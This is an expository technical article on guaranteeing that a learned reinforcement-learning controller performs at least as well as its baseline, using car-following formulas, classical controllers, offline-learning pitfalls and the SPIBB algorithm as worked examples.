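# Guaranteeing that a learned controller performs at least as well as its fallback

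## Background: controllers, returns and how learning can make things worse

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a system into actions on it, such as how hard to brake or how far to open a valve. Engineers have traditionally written controllers by hand or derived them from a physics model. Reinforcement learning instead uses experience to adjust a policy (any rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state) so that it collects more of a numerical reward. Where a working controller already exists, the learned policy could perform worse, so the engineer would like a guarantee that it performs at least as well. The existing controller is called the baseline, and it is also the fallback if it stays available to take over while the system runs.

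A bad replacement can be hard to undo. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) point out that most real-world learned agents run on many devices at once and can't be patched quickly, and that outcomes in crop management or clinical tests may not be known for several years.

A car following another in a single lane can use a short formula as its baseline controller. The formula, of which the intelligent driver model is the standard example, sets the acceleration from the car's speed, the gap ahead and the closing speed. An engineer suspects that the formula brakes too early and trains a policy to replace it. *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a learned car-following model, with rewards for safety and comfort, that had no accidents in any of its simulated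 tests, including some that pushed it to its limits. But the engineer wants a policy that never does worse than the formula already in the car, and a set of simulations without accidents doesn't guarantee that.

### States, rewards and values

The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for each step, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a distribution over starting states. For the car, the state is the speed, the gap and the closing speed, and the action is an acceleration. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, close to 1 when the car keeps a safe gap at a sensible speed without jerking, and 0 at every step after a crash.

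"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. On a real road this is approximately true at best. A state made up of speeds and gaps doesn't include whether the road is wet, so the policy can receive the same state in two situations that turn out differently.

The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. For a controller that acts ten times a second, 100 steps is ten seconds. If each reward is at most 1, the largest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$.

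Three quantities describe how good a policy $\pi$ is, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* gives them their standard definitions. The value of a state is the expected return from following $\pi$ from there:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ \pi,\ s_0=s\Big].$$

The action value is the expected return from taking some action $a$ now, whatever $\pi$ would have done, and following $\pi$ from the next step on:

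$$Q_\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_\pi(s')\big].$$

The advantage is the difference between them, $A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$.

We write $b$ for the baseline. Suppose that with a 30-metre gap the formula would start braking, and its expected return from there is 80. If the car instead held its speed for one step and then handed control back to the formula, the expected return would be 79.9, so holding speed has an advantage of −0.1 over the baseline in that state. An advantage therefore measures how much the expected return changes when the car departs from the baseline for one step and follows it afterwards.

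### The gap between two policies

A learned policy departs from the baseline at many steps, and the baseline doesn't take over in between. For each step, we can still calculate how much the return would change if the baseline took over at the next step. These changes add up to the exact difference in return between the two policies, provided we sum them along the path the new policy takes.

Run the new policy $\pi$ from a state $s_0$ and look at the baseline's value function $V_b$ along the way. The following sum telescopes, since each term cancels part of the next:

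$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big[\gamma V_b(s_{t+1}) - V_b(s_t)\big] = -V_b(s_0).$$

Adding the new policy's discounted rewards to both sides and taking expectations gives

$$V_\pi(s_0) - V_b(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma V_b(s_{t+1}) - V_b(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Given the state and action at step $t$, the expected value of the inner bracket is $Q_b(s_t,a_t) - V_b(s_t)$, which is the advantage $A_b(s_t,a_t)$. The weights $\gamma^t$ sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so dividing by that total turns the sum into a weighted average. With $J$ for the expected return over the starting states, and $d_\pi$ for the distribution of states that $\pi$ visits (a visit at step $t$ has weight proportional to $\gamma^t$), the result is

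$$J(\pi) - J(b) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi,\ a\sim\pi}\big[A_b(s,a)\big].$$

This is the performance-difference identity. Kakade and Langford (2002) stated it as a lemma in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, though earlier analyses had used it implicitly. It holds exactly, however much the new policy differs from the baseline.

In the car example, suppose the learned policy's actions have an average advantage of −0.1 per step. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the loss is $0.1/0.01 = 10$ units of return, a tenth of the maximum. The deficit would be hard to notice in any single decision, but it adds up to a large loss because the policy repeats it.

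The same loss of 10 can also come from a rare crash. Suppose the learned policy matches the formula exactly, except in one state that makes up a thousandth of its weighted visits, where it causes a crash that forfeits the full 100 units. The average advantage is again −0.1. Expected return is therefore the same for a slightly uncomfortable car and an occasionally lethal one, so a guarantee stated in terms of expected return does not distinguish between them.

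### The policy improvement theorem

The identity holds from any single starting state as well as on average. Suppose that in every state the new policy's actions have an expected advantage of at least zero:

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A_b(s,a) \ge 0 \quad\text{for all } s.$$

Then, for every starting state $s$, the right-hand side of the identity is an average of non-negative numbers, so $V_\pi(s) \ge V_b(s)$. This is the classical policy improvement theorem.

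A policy meets the condition if it takes the action with the highest $Q_b$ in each state. That action is worth at least as much as whatever the baseline does, so its advantage cannot be negative. Repeating this step with each new policy as the next baseline is called policy iteration, and it never lowers the action value of any action in any state. With perfect knowledge, then, a learner can guarantee that it never does worse than the baseline without giving up any performance.

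Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) note in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A learned policy might ease off early, which counts as a small loss if the formula takes over afterwards. But if the learned policy stays in control, it might more than recover that loss by handling the resulting gap better than the formula would. Requiring a non-negative advantage in every state rules out such policies, but it lets us check the condition one state at a time.

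### Why the theorem fails in practice

The theorem needs the true advantages. An engineer has estimates, typically from a log of the baseline's driving.

In the simplest setting, with a finite list of states and actions, the size of the error depends on how often the log contains each action in each state. Nadjahi and colleagues use a standard bound: with probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimate of the baseline's action values lies within

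$$V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)}\log\frac{2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\delta}}$$

of the truth, where $N(s,a)$ is the state-action count, $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $V_{\max}$ bounds the size of the return. Take 1,000 states, 5 accelerations, $\delta = 0.05$ and 100 tries of each action in each state. The bound comes to about half of $V_{\max}$, or 50 units in the car example, when the advantages that matter may be a tenth of a unit. Typical errors will be a good deal smaller than this worst case. But the log of a deterministic formula contains only one action per state, and for every other action the count is zero.

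Small errors in estimated value can also cause large losses in performance. Kakade and Langford cite a bound under which a policy that acts greedily on a value estimate, off by at most $\varepsilon$ in any state, can fall short of the old policy by up to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and values that range over 100 units, an error of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, or half a percent of the range, allows a loss of up to 99 units.

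Optimisation makes matters worse because it favours actions whose value is overestimated. If ten accelerations are all exactly as good as the baseline's, and each estimate has an independent, unbiased, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 too high on average. A policy that picks the acceleration with the highest estimate appears to gain about 1.5 units per decision but actually gains nothing. If some of the ten are worse than the baseline, the policy will sometimes pick one of those, and it is more likely to pick an action by luck when the data on that action are poor.

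Most algorithms estimate the value of an action as the reward plus $\gamma$ times the estimated value of the best action in the next state, so an overestimate in one state raises the estimates for the states that lead to it. If each update adds the same bias, the total bias can approach $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that amount.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the underlying problem extrapolation error, in which a neural network assigns unrealistic values to state-action pairs that are not in the data. They tested for it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using a standard algorithm (DDPG) that learned only from recorded data. In one test the data came from a million steps of a noisy, exploring agent, and in another from a trained expert. In the third and most informative test, two agents learned at the same time from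 identical data, but only one chose the recorded actions. In all three tests, the agent that learned only from the recorded data did significantly worse than the policy that had gathered it, and in the shared-data test it did worse in every trial.

Their explanation is that an agent that can act will try an action it overrates, get a disappointing result and lower its estimate. An agent learning from a fixed log cannot test the action, so the overestimate remains. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reported a similar pattern on Atari games, where the algorithms of the time performed worse than the policy that had produced their data.

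Algorithms have improved since, mostly by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions, but the problem remains. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) varied the strength of this constraint in TD3+BC, a common method that maximises estimated value while penalising distance from the data. Across nine simulated locomotion tasks, the mean score was 66.6 under a tight constraint, 41.9 under a looser one and 19.3 under the loosest. Splitting the improvement into four smaller steps, each kept close to the previous policy, raised the 41.9 to 79.9, so part of the drop came from how the method took its steps. Even with this change, the loosest settings averaged only 41.4.

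### States the data do not cover

The identity averages advantages over $d_\pi$, the states that the *new* policy visits, but the log covers the states that the baseline visits. Better estimates on the logged states would therefore not be enough to show whether the new policy performs better. A learned policy that follows more closely will spend its time at short gaps that the cautious formula rarely produced, and its performance relative to the baseline depends on its advantages there.

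Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch", and one of their bounds shows how much it can matter. Let $\bar A$ be the new policy's average advantage over the states the *baseline* visits, and let $\varepsilon$ now be the largest magnitude of the new policy's expected advantage in any state. Switching completely to the new policy then gives a change in return of at least $(\bar A - 2\gamma\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so $\bar A \le \varepsilon$, and the bound is therefore never positive when $\gamma$ is above one half. Under this bound, good results on the baseline's states are not enough to certify a full replacement.

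Driving research isolates this effect fairly well, because many learned planners imitate recorded human driving and do not maximise estimated values. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared four of them with the car-following formula on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The learned planners were far better at predicting what the human driver had done, scoring 64 to 86 against the formula's 38. When each planner had to drive among reacting traffic, the formula scored 77 and the learned planners scored 50, 54, 55 and 72. In one scenario, a learned planner's small errors began to compound half a second into the simulation, and it eventually left the road.

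The comparison somewhat favored the formula. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the nuPlan benchmark, notes that the simulated traffic uses a similar car-following model, which may give the formula an unfair advantage. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced that traffic with a more realistic learned model. The formula then scored 70.75 on a random set of scenarios, while three older learned planners scored 59.79 to 66.28 and two newer ones scored 84.98 and 88.46. A stronger rule-based planner still led on that set with 90.62, but on a harder set it scored 67.33 and the best learned planner scored 75.70.

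Learned planners can now beat a respectable baseline, some by a wide margin, but others lose to it. The ranking also changes with the traffic model and the choice of scenarios. An engineer therefore cannot infer from a method's general quality that a particular policy will beat the baseline on a particular road.

### Where a guarantee can be enforced

There are three points at which an engineer can step in: during training, in a test before release, and during operation.

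During training, the algorithm can allow the policy to depart from the baseline only for actions whose advantages the data can support. Baseline bootstrapping, the method of Laroche and colleagues, does this by copying the baseline's action probabilities wherever the log has little data.

A candidate policy can be tested before release, regardless of how it was produced. The test estimates the candidate's return and computes a lower confidence bound on it. The candidate replaces the baseline only if that bound is high enough. The estimate can come from trial runs or from the existing log, but an estimate from the log is again limited by the shortage of data on unfamiliar actions.

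During operation, a monitor can check the learned policy and switch to the fallback when a dangerous situation is near. This does not require an accurate forecast of the policy's return, but the switch must happen while the fallback can still avoid the danger. If the learned policy has brought the car within five metres of a braking lorry at motorway speed, switching to the fallback will not prevent the collision.

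## Choosing the fallback and stating what is guaranteed

All three safeguards guarantee performance only relative to the baseline. If the car-following formula crashes in some situation, a policy that performs exactly as well may crash there too. So the engineer must first find out what the existing controller achieves, and then decide what "at least as well" means. For several kinds of controller, theorems establish part of what the controller achieves, but each theorem makes assumptions that a real machine may not meet.

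### The car-following formula

The intelligent driver model has three inputs: the car's speed $v$, the bumper-to-bumper gap $g$, and the closing speed $\Delta v$, which is the car's speed minus the leader's. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, give the acceleration as

$$\dot v = a_{\max}\Big[1-\Big(\frac{v}{v_0}\Big)^4-\Big(\frac{g^*}{g}\Big)^2\Big],\qquad g^* = g_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_{\max}\,b_{\text{comf}}}}.$$

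$v_0$ is the desired speed, $a_{\max}$ the maximum acceleration and $b_{\text{comf}}$ a comfortable braking rate. The desired gap $g^*$ is the sum of a standstill distance $g_0$, the distance the car covers in a headway of $T$ seconds, and a term that grows with the speed at which the car closes in on the one ahead. On an empty road only the first two terms in the bracket matter, and the car accelerates towards $v_0$.

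Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 50 m behind a leader travelling at 15 m/s. Its desired speed is 30 m/s, its standstill distance is 10 m, its headway is 1.5 s, its maximum acceleration is 2 m/s² and its comfortable braking is 5 m/s². The desired gap is $10 + 30 + 100/(2\sqrt{10}) \approx 55.8$ m, a little more than the actual gap. The acceleration is $2\,[1 - 0.198 - 1.246] \approx -0.89$ m/s², so the car brakes gently. If the leader holds its speed, the car settles at 15 m/s with a gap of about 34 m.

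In an emergency, the formula brakes harder than necessary. Suppose the car is approaching a stationary obstacle, and let $k = v^2/2g$ be the constant deceleration that would stop it just in time. Apart from the standstill and headway terms, the formula's braking is about $k^2/b_{\text{comf}}$. At 20 m/s and 80 m away, $k$ is 2.5 m/s² and the car brakes at only 1.25 m/s², so it must brake harder later. At the same speed and 25 m away, $k$ is 8 m/s² and the formula gives 12.8 m/s². Treiber and colleagues base their argument that the model is collision-free on this behaviour, but a real car can't brake at 12.8 m/s². In *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009) take 8 m/s² as the physical limit and note that the model has no explicit reaction time.

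*Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)* (Albeaik, Bayen and colleagues, 2021) proves a positive lower bound on the gap, provided that the leader never reverses and the equations have a solution throughout. For the car above, closing on a leader that never brakes harder than 5 m/s², the bound is about 0.55 m. That is enough to avoid a collision in the idealised model, but it leaves almost no room for sensor error or a slow brake.

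The same paper describes starting positions from which the formula fails. If a stationary car is closer to its leader than the standstill distance, the formula makes it reverse. With our parameters and a gap of 5 m, the acceleration is −6 m/s². In one of the simulations, the speed diverged to minus infinity after about a second. Albeaik and colleagues note that such positions may be frequent in simulations with lane changes and on-ramps. They propose several repairs. The simplest stops the speed from going below zero, but it can leave the car stationary for too long.

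The formula can brake too hard even in an ordinary cut-in. Kesting and colleagues simulated a car merging 10 m ahead at the same speed, 80 km/h. A human driver would see this as only mildly critical, but the formula braked at the 8 m/s² limit. Their modified version, which engineers have installed in test cars, stayed within a comfortable 2 m/s².

### The lane-change rule

For lane changes, engineers often pair the formula with a rule named MOBIL, short for "minimising overall braking induced by lane changes". The rule uses the car-following formula to predict the acceleration of three vehicles with and without the change: the car itself, the follower it would have in the new lane, and the follower it has now. The incentive criterion, which Georgantas (2016), in *Vehicle path and traffic flow optimization via lane changing*, explains term by term, is

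$$\tilde a_{\text{car}} - a_{\text{car}} + p\,\big(\tilde a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{new}} + \tilde a_{\text{old}} - a_{\text{old}}\big) > \Delta a_{\text{th}}.$$

A tilde marks the acceleration after the lane change. The politeness factor $p$ sets how much weight the effect on the followers gets, and the threshold $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$ prevents changes for a trivial gain. A separate safety criterion forbids the change if the new follower would have to brake harder than a set limit, which is 4 m/s² in *Predicting highway lane-changing maneuvers* (2022).

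Suppose the lane beside our braking car is clear ahead and has one vehicle 50 m behind, travelling at 25 m/s, and no vehicle is following our car in its current lane. Changing lanes would raise our car's acceleration from −0.89 to 1.60 m/s², a gain of 2.49. The new follower's acceleration, if it has the same parameters, would fall from 1.04 to −2.58 m/s², a loss of 3.62. With a threshold of 0.2, our car changes lanes at $p = 0.5$ but not at $p = 1$.

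If the follower were moved up to 30 m, it would have to brake at 9 m/s², so the safety criterion would forbid the change. The incentive criterion alone would still allow it at $p = 0.2$. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (Huang, Sheng and Chen, 2024) uses the formula and MOBIL together as a baseline for learned driving but states only the incentive criterion. An engineer who builds the baseline from its equations should add the safety criterion.

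Georgantas notes that the combined model is accident-free if the car-following model is. That condition is doubtful, because lane changes produce the small gaps at which the formula has problems. The rule is also hard to fit to real drivers. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) uses standard parameter values from the literature because its highway data contain too few lane changes to estimate the parameters reliably.

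### Fallbacks from control theory

Outside driving, the existing controller is usually a PID controller. *On the Capability of PID Control for Nonlinear Uncertain Systems* (2016) puts the share in process control at more than 95% of control loops. Such a controller computes its action from the error $e$ between target and measurement, the integral of the error, and its rate of change:

$$u = k_p\,e + k_i\!\int\! e\,dt + k_d\,\dot e.$$

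Engineers often choose the three gains by trial and error. Zhao, Zhu and Guo (2026), in *Necessary and Sufficient Criteria for Global PID Regulation of Nonlinear Uncertain Systems*, found exactly which gains work for a large class of systems whose acceleration is an unknown smooth function of position, velocity and control input. The engineer needs a bound $L_1$ on how strongly a displacement can push the system further away, a similar bound $L_2$ for velocity, and a minimum effect of the input, scaled to 1. The controller then brings every system in the class to any constant target from any starting state if and only if

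$$k_i > 0,\qquad k_p > L_1,\qquad (k_p - L_1)(k_d - L_2) > k_i.$$

With $L_1 = 2$, $L_2 = 1$, $k_i = 3$ and $k_p = 5$, for instance, $k_d$ must be greater than 2.

This is a strong result for such a simple controller, but it concerns only where the system ends up. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which no choice of admissible gains guarantees exponential convergence. The theorem also allows a robot arm to overshoot into a wall on the way to its target. The model has no delay and no limit on the actuator's force.

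A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is for systems whose dynamics are close to linear. It applies a fixed matrix of gains to the state, chosen to minimise a cost that is quadratic in the deviation from the target and in the control effort. If the model is exact and sensors measure the whole state, no controller has a lower cost, so a learned policy could improve only on what the model or the cost leaves out. The system also stays stable if the actuators respond with more than half of the intended strength, or with a phase lag of less than 60°, which are the classical margins given in *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (2023).

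These margins no longer hold if the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements. The optimal controller for that case (LQG) can be arbitrarily fragile to errors in the model. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) showed that, for some systems whose LQG controllers are fragile, any method that derives a linear controller from recorded data needs a great deal of data.

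*Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) compares a range of LQG controllers with a controller that engineers at the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory tuned by hand. Every LQG controller that beat the hand-tuned one on both measures of performance had a poor phase margin. A replacement can therefore score higher than the baseline and still lose robustness that the engineers had deliberately built in. A guarantee about return doesn't protect robustness unless the reward includes it.

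Model predictive control (MPC) handles constraints directly. It uses a model to plan the next $N$ actions, applies the first one and plans again from the new state. However, it can reach a state from which no plan satisfies the constraints. The usual remedy is to make every plan end in a terminal set, where a simple known controller can keep the system indefinitely. The rest of the old plan, followed by one action from the terminal controller, is then always a valid plan at the next step. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that this argument needs an exact model and fixed constraints. A car that cuts in changes the constraints, and an optimiser that runs out of time may not return a valid plan.

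The terminal set also limits where the controller can start, and *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) recommends a large one for that reason. Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, replace the set with an extra weighted term in the cost, and certify regions of starting states that grow with the weight. They also bound how far the controller's cost can be from the optimum. This limits how much any learned policy could gain on that cost, which can help an engineer decide whether to train a replacement.

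A certified backup controller only has to keep the system within its constraints from any state in its recoverable set. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches to such a controller when it predicts a loss of safety. On a quiet road, braking to a standstill may be a good backup, but it would be a poor baseline because a stopped car makes no progress. An engineer may therefore want two controllers, a baseline for the learned controller to beat and a backup for the monitor to switch to.

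### What "at least as well" can mean

Guarantees in the literature differ in what they compare and when they compare it. Most also come with a probability of failure. In the table, $\pi$ is the learned policy and $b$ is the baseline.

| Guarantee | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Expected return | $J(\pi) \ge J(b) - \zeta$, averaged over starting states, with tolerance $\zeta$ |
| Value in every state | $V_\pi(s) \ge V_b(s)$ for every state $s$ |
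| Cumulative reward during learning | At every moment, total reward so far is at least $(1-\alpha)$ times what the baseline would have earned |
| Reward in every episode | The return of each single episode is at least a stated floor |
| No constraint violation | The system never leaves the permitted states |
| Reaching and holding a goal | The distance to a goal region tends to zero, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ |

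If a controller's value is at least as high as its fallback's in every state, its expected return is also at least as high for any distribution of starting states. The converse is false. A driving policy could be better than its fallback in dry weather and worse in fog, and still have a higher average return because fog is rare. If the car later moves to a foggy region, the guarantee on the average no longer applies.

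A floor on the return of every episode implies the same floor on the expected return. If the floor is the baseline's average return, it also implies the cumulative guarantee at the end of each episode, provided the baseline's total is computed from its expected return. But that floor may be unrealistic. A baseline that returns 90 half the time and 110 the other half averages 100, so it falls below its own average in half of its episodes. A weaker version requires only that the policy used in each episode has an expected return above the floor.

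The cumulative guarantee doesn't set a floor on each episode, because reward from earlier episodes can offset a later loss. Suppose the baseline earns 100 per episode and $\alpha = 0.1$. A learner that matches the baseline for 100 episodes has earned 10,000, and the guarantee requires a total of only 9,090 after the next episode. The learner could therefore score −910 in that episode and still meet the guarantee.

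Satisfying constraints, earning a high return and reaching a goal are logically separate properties. A parked car violates no constraints but earns little return, while a fast driver may earn a high return despite crashing. Malaniya and colleagues' method passes a fallback's goal-reaching property on to a combined policy, but they state that it does not detect or prevent constraint violations. Their basic definition of goal reaching also has no deadline, although they prove bounds on the time taken under stronger assumptions.

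Huang and colleagues promise that their learned policy will perform at least as well as the physics-based one, even if the human supervision gets worse. Their theorem is about expected return, which they treat as an objective measure of driving safety, so they conclude that the learned policy is also at least as safe. This would follow if an episode returned 1 without a crash and 0 with one, since the expected return would then be the probability of avoiding a crash, but it does not follow if the reward also includes speed or comfort.

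### When the average hides rare failures

Suppose a fallback always returns 100. A learned policy returns 112 in 99.9% of episodes and −1,000 in the rest, which are crashes. Its mean is

$$0.999\times 112 - 0.001\times 1000 \approx 110.9,$$

so it satisfies a guarantee on expected return with room to spare. A fleet that runs 10,000 episodes a day would have about ten crashes a day, where the fallback had none.

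The guarantee would allow a much higher crash rate, because the learned policy's mean stays above 100 until crashes happen in about 1.08% of episodes, or one in 93. A larger penalty lowers the permitted rate but doesn't eliminate it. With a penalty of 100,000, the guarantee would still permit a crash in about one in 8,300 episodes. The engineer would have to choose a penalty that makes the permitted rate acceptable, which requires some idea of how much the policy gains in normal operation.

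Other summaries do show the difference. The average over the worst 1% of runs (the 1%-CVaR) is 100 for the fallback and 0.8 for the learned policy. Requiring a minimum score in every episode would rule out the learned policy entirely. But both criteria are hard to check by testing, because the policy has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a crash and scoring 112 in every one.

### Measuring the baseline

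Most theorems about controllers concern stability or constraints, so the engineer usually has to measure the baseline's return. This is easier than evaluating a new policy, since the existing controller's logs already show what happens when it is in charge. Suppose we scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and have $n$ independent episodes. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true mean is no lower than the sample mean minus

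$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is about 0.039. In the car example, where returns go up to 100, that is 3.9 units.

A comparison needs a lower bound on the candidate's performance and an upper bound on the baseline's, because the baseline's true mean may be higher than its sample mean. To resolve a difference of 0.01, we can give each policy a margin of 0.005 and half of the 5% failure probability. This requires $\ln(40)/(2\times 0.005^2)$, or about 74,000, episodes per policy. A difference of 0.1 requires about 740.

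Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance the returns could have. If their standard deviation is only 0.1, a normal approximation reduces the 74,000 to around 1,500. In simulation, the engineer can reduce the number further by running both controllers from the same starting positions behind the same leader and averaging the differences in return. Both methods are risky if failures are rare, because a sample without crashes makes the variance look small. In the crash example, returns range from −1,000 to 112, so the Hoeffding margin for 1,000 episodes is 43 units. Even if every episode returned 112, the lower bound would be only 69, too low to show that the policy beats 100.

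The engineer has to measure the controller that will run. Albeaik and colleagues note that common traffic simulators clip the car-following formula when its values become extreme, and that the clipped version may lose properties of the original. A theorem about the formula and a score from the simulator may therefore describe two different controllers. The episodes should also be independent, so 1,000 overlapping stretches of one motorway journey do not count as 1,000 episodes. If someone retunes the baseline, the engineer has to measure it again.

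### Weak baselines

A guarantee of matching a poor baseline is easy to keep but not very useful. The car in our example had a standstill distance of 10 m, while Kesting and colleagues use 2 m for cars. With 2 m, the braking in the worked step falls from 0.89 to 0.22 m/s². If the reward favours smooth driving, a learned policy could beat the 10 m baseline just by following more closely, and the engineer could have got the same improvement by changing the standstill distance alone.

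The nuPlan-R simulations show the same effect with real planners. On the random set of scenarios, the two newer learned planners would pass an "at least as well" test against the car-following formula but fail it against the stronger rule-based planner.

It makes sense to tune the existing controller first and to compare the learned policy with the best conventional alternative, even if the company currently uses something worse. However, a better baseline leaves a smaller gain to detect, and halving the gain quadruples the number of test episodes needed.

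## Learning from recorded data without losing to the baseline

An engineer who has tuned and measured the baseline usually also has a log of its operation. Learning from that log takes few resources and doesn't require running an untested policy on the real system. But to guarantee performance at least as good as the baseline's, a method needs a rule for handling actions with little or no data in the log.

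### The worst-case gain

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, look for a policy that does at least as well as the baseline in every model that the data allow. For each state and action, the log gives estimated probabilities for the next state and an error bound that shrinks as the state-action count grows. The plausible models, $\mathcal M$, are those whose probabilities stay within the error bounds everywhere. With $J_M$ for the expected return in model $M$, the problem is

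$$\max_\pi\ \min_{M\in\mathcal M}\ \big[J_M(\pi) - J_M(b)\big].$$

The largest worst-case gain over the baseline cannot be negative, because the baseline is a candidate policy and its gain over itself is zero in every model. If the true system is among the plausible models, the chosen policy's gain on the true system is at least this large. A concentration inequality can set the error bounds so that the plausible models include the true system with probability at least $1-\delta$.

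The subtraction belongs inside the minimum because bounding the two policies separately, as in the previous section, can be far too strict. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, the new policy earns 1 more than the baseline in a state where the model is precise. In another state, both policies act identically and earn either +10 or −10, depending on which model is right. The new policy therefore returns 11 or −9, and the baseline returns 10 or −10. The new policy is better by exactly 1 in both models, but it would be rejected if the bounds were computed separately, because its lower bound of −9 is below the baseline's upper bound of +10.

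The best policy may have to randomise. Suppose two models are plausible. One action gains 1 in the first model and nothing in the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with a coin flip guarantees an expected gain of 0.5 under either model.

The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Even computing the worst-case gain of one fixed policy is NP-hard, because a single model has to be bad for the new policy and good for the baseline. If the engineer knows exactly what the baseline's actions do, the baseline's return is a constant. The engineer then only has to maximise the new policy's worst-case return, which takes polynomial time.

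Petrik and colleagues turn this special case into an approximate algorithm by setting the error bound to zero for the baseline's actions. They tested it on trading energy with a battery, where the physics of charging is well known and the only uncertainty is how prices move between ten levels. The algorithm did best in most cases, though the results average only five runs. The approximation is reasonable if the baseline is deterministic and has a long log. Laroche and colleagues point out that if the baseline sometimes tries every action, all the error bounds become zero and the method treats the estimated model as exact.

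### Baseline bootstrapping

Laroche and colleagues avoid the search over models by using a rule about counts. Their algorithm, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), has four steps:

1. Count how often each action occurs in each state of the log.
2. Mark a state-action pair as rare if its count is below a threshold $N_\wedge$.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities and rewards from the frequencies in the log.
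4. Starting from the baseline, compute the policy's action values in the estimated model. In each state, give every rare action exactly its baseline probability, and give all the remaining probability to the best of the other actions. Repeat until the policy stops changing.

In this example, a car's baseline chooses at random among four accelerations. The log contains 40 visits to one state, and the threshold is 10, so hard braking and speeding up count as rare. The probabilities and value estimates below come from an example by Laroche and colleagues, but the driving labels and counts are only illustrative.

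| Action | Count | Estimated value | Baseline | SPIBB | Variant that can only cut rare actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Brake gently | 16 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold speed | 12 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Speed up | 8 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

SPIBB raises the estimated value of the decision from the baseline's 2.6 to 3.0. An unconstrained learner would always speed up, for an estimated value of 4. But if the eight examples of speeding up were lucky and the action is really worth 0, the unconstrained learner gets 0, the baseline gets 1.8, and SPIBB gets 2.2. SPIBB is still 0.4 ahead of the baseline because its gain comes entirely from replacing gentle braking with holding speed, and the log has more data on both of those actions than on speeding up.

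The theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's expected return is at least the baseline's less a tolerance of

$$\zeta = \varepsilon\,\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;-\;\big[\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(b)\big],\qquad \varepsilon^2=\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\Big(|\mathcal S|\ln 2+\ln\frac{2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\delta}\Big).$$

Here $\hat J$ is the expected return in the estimated model, and $\varepsilon$ bounds the error in the estimated probabilities for every pair that is not rare. The first term of $\zeta$ allows for errors in the model. The bracket is the estimated gain, which can't be negative because the baseline also satisfies the constraint.

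Earlier bounds of this kind depended on the smallest count anywhere in the log, which is often zero. Here the engineer chooses the threshold $N_\wedge$. A higher threshold makes the guarantee tighter but leaves fewer places to improve, and at the extreme the algorithm returns the baseline. The thresholds that work in practice are far too low for the theorem to give a useful guarantee, so the evidence for them is experimental. For example, at a threshold of 20 in a problem with 25 states and 4 actions, the first term of the bound is over 100 (at $\gamma=0.95$ and $\delta=0.05$), although no return exceeds 1.

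The proof treats rare actions as part of the environment. The old and new policies take them with the same probability, so the log is needed only to estimate what happens on average when the baseline chooses among them. This is why the theorem requires the log to come from running the baseline.

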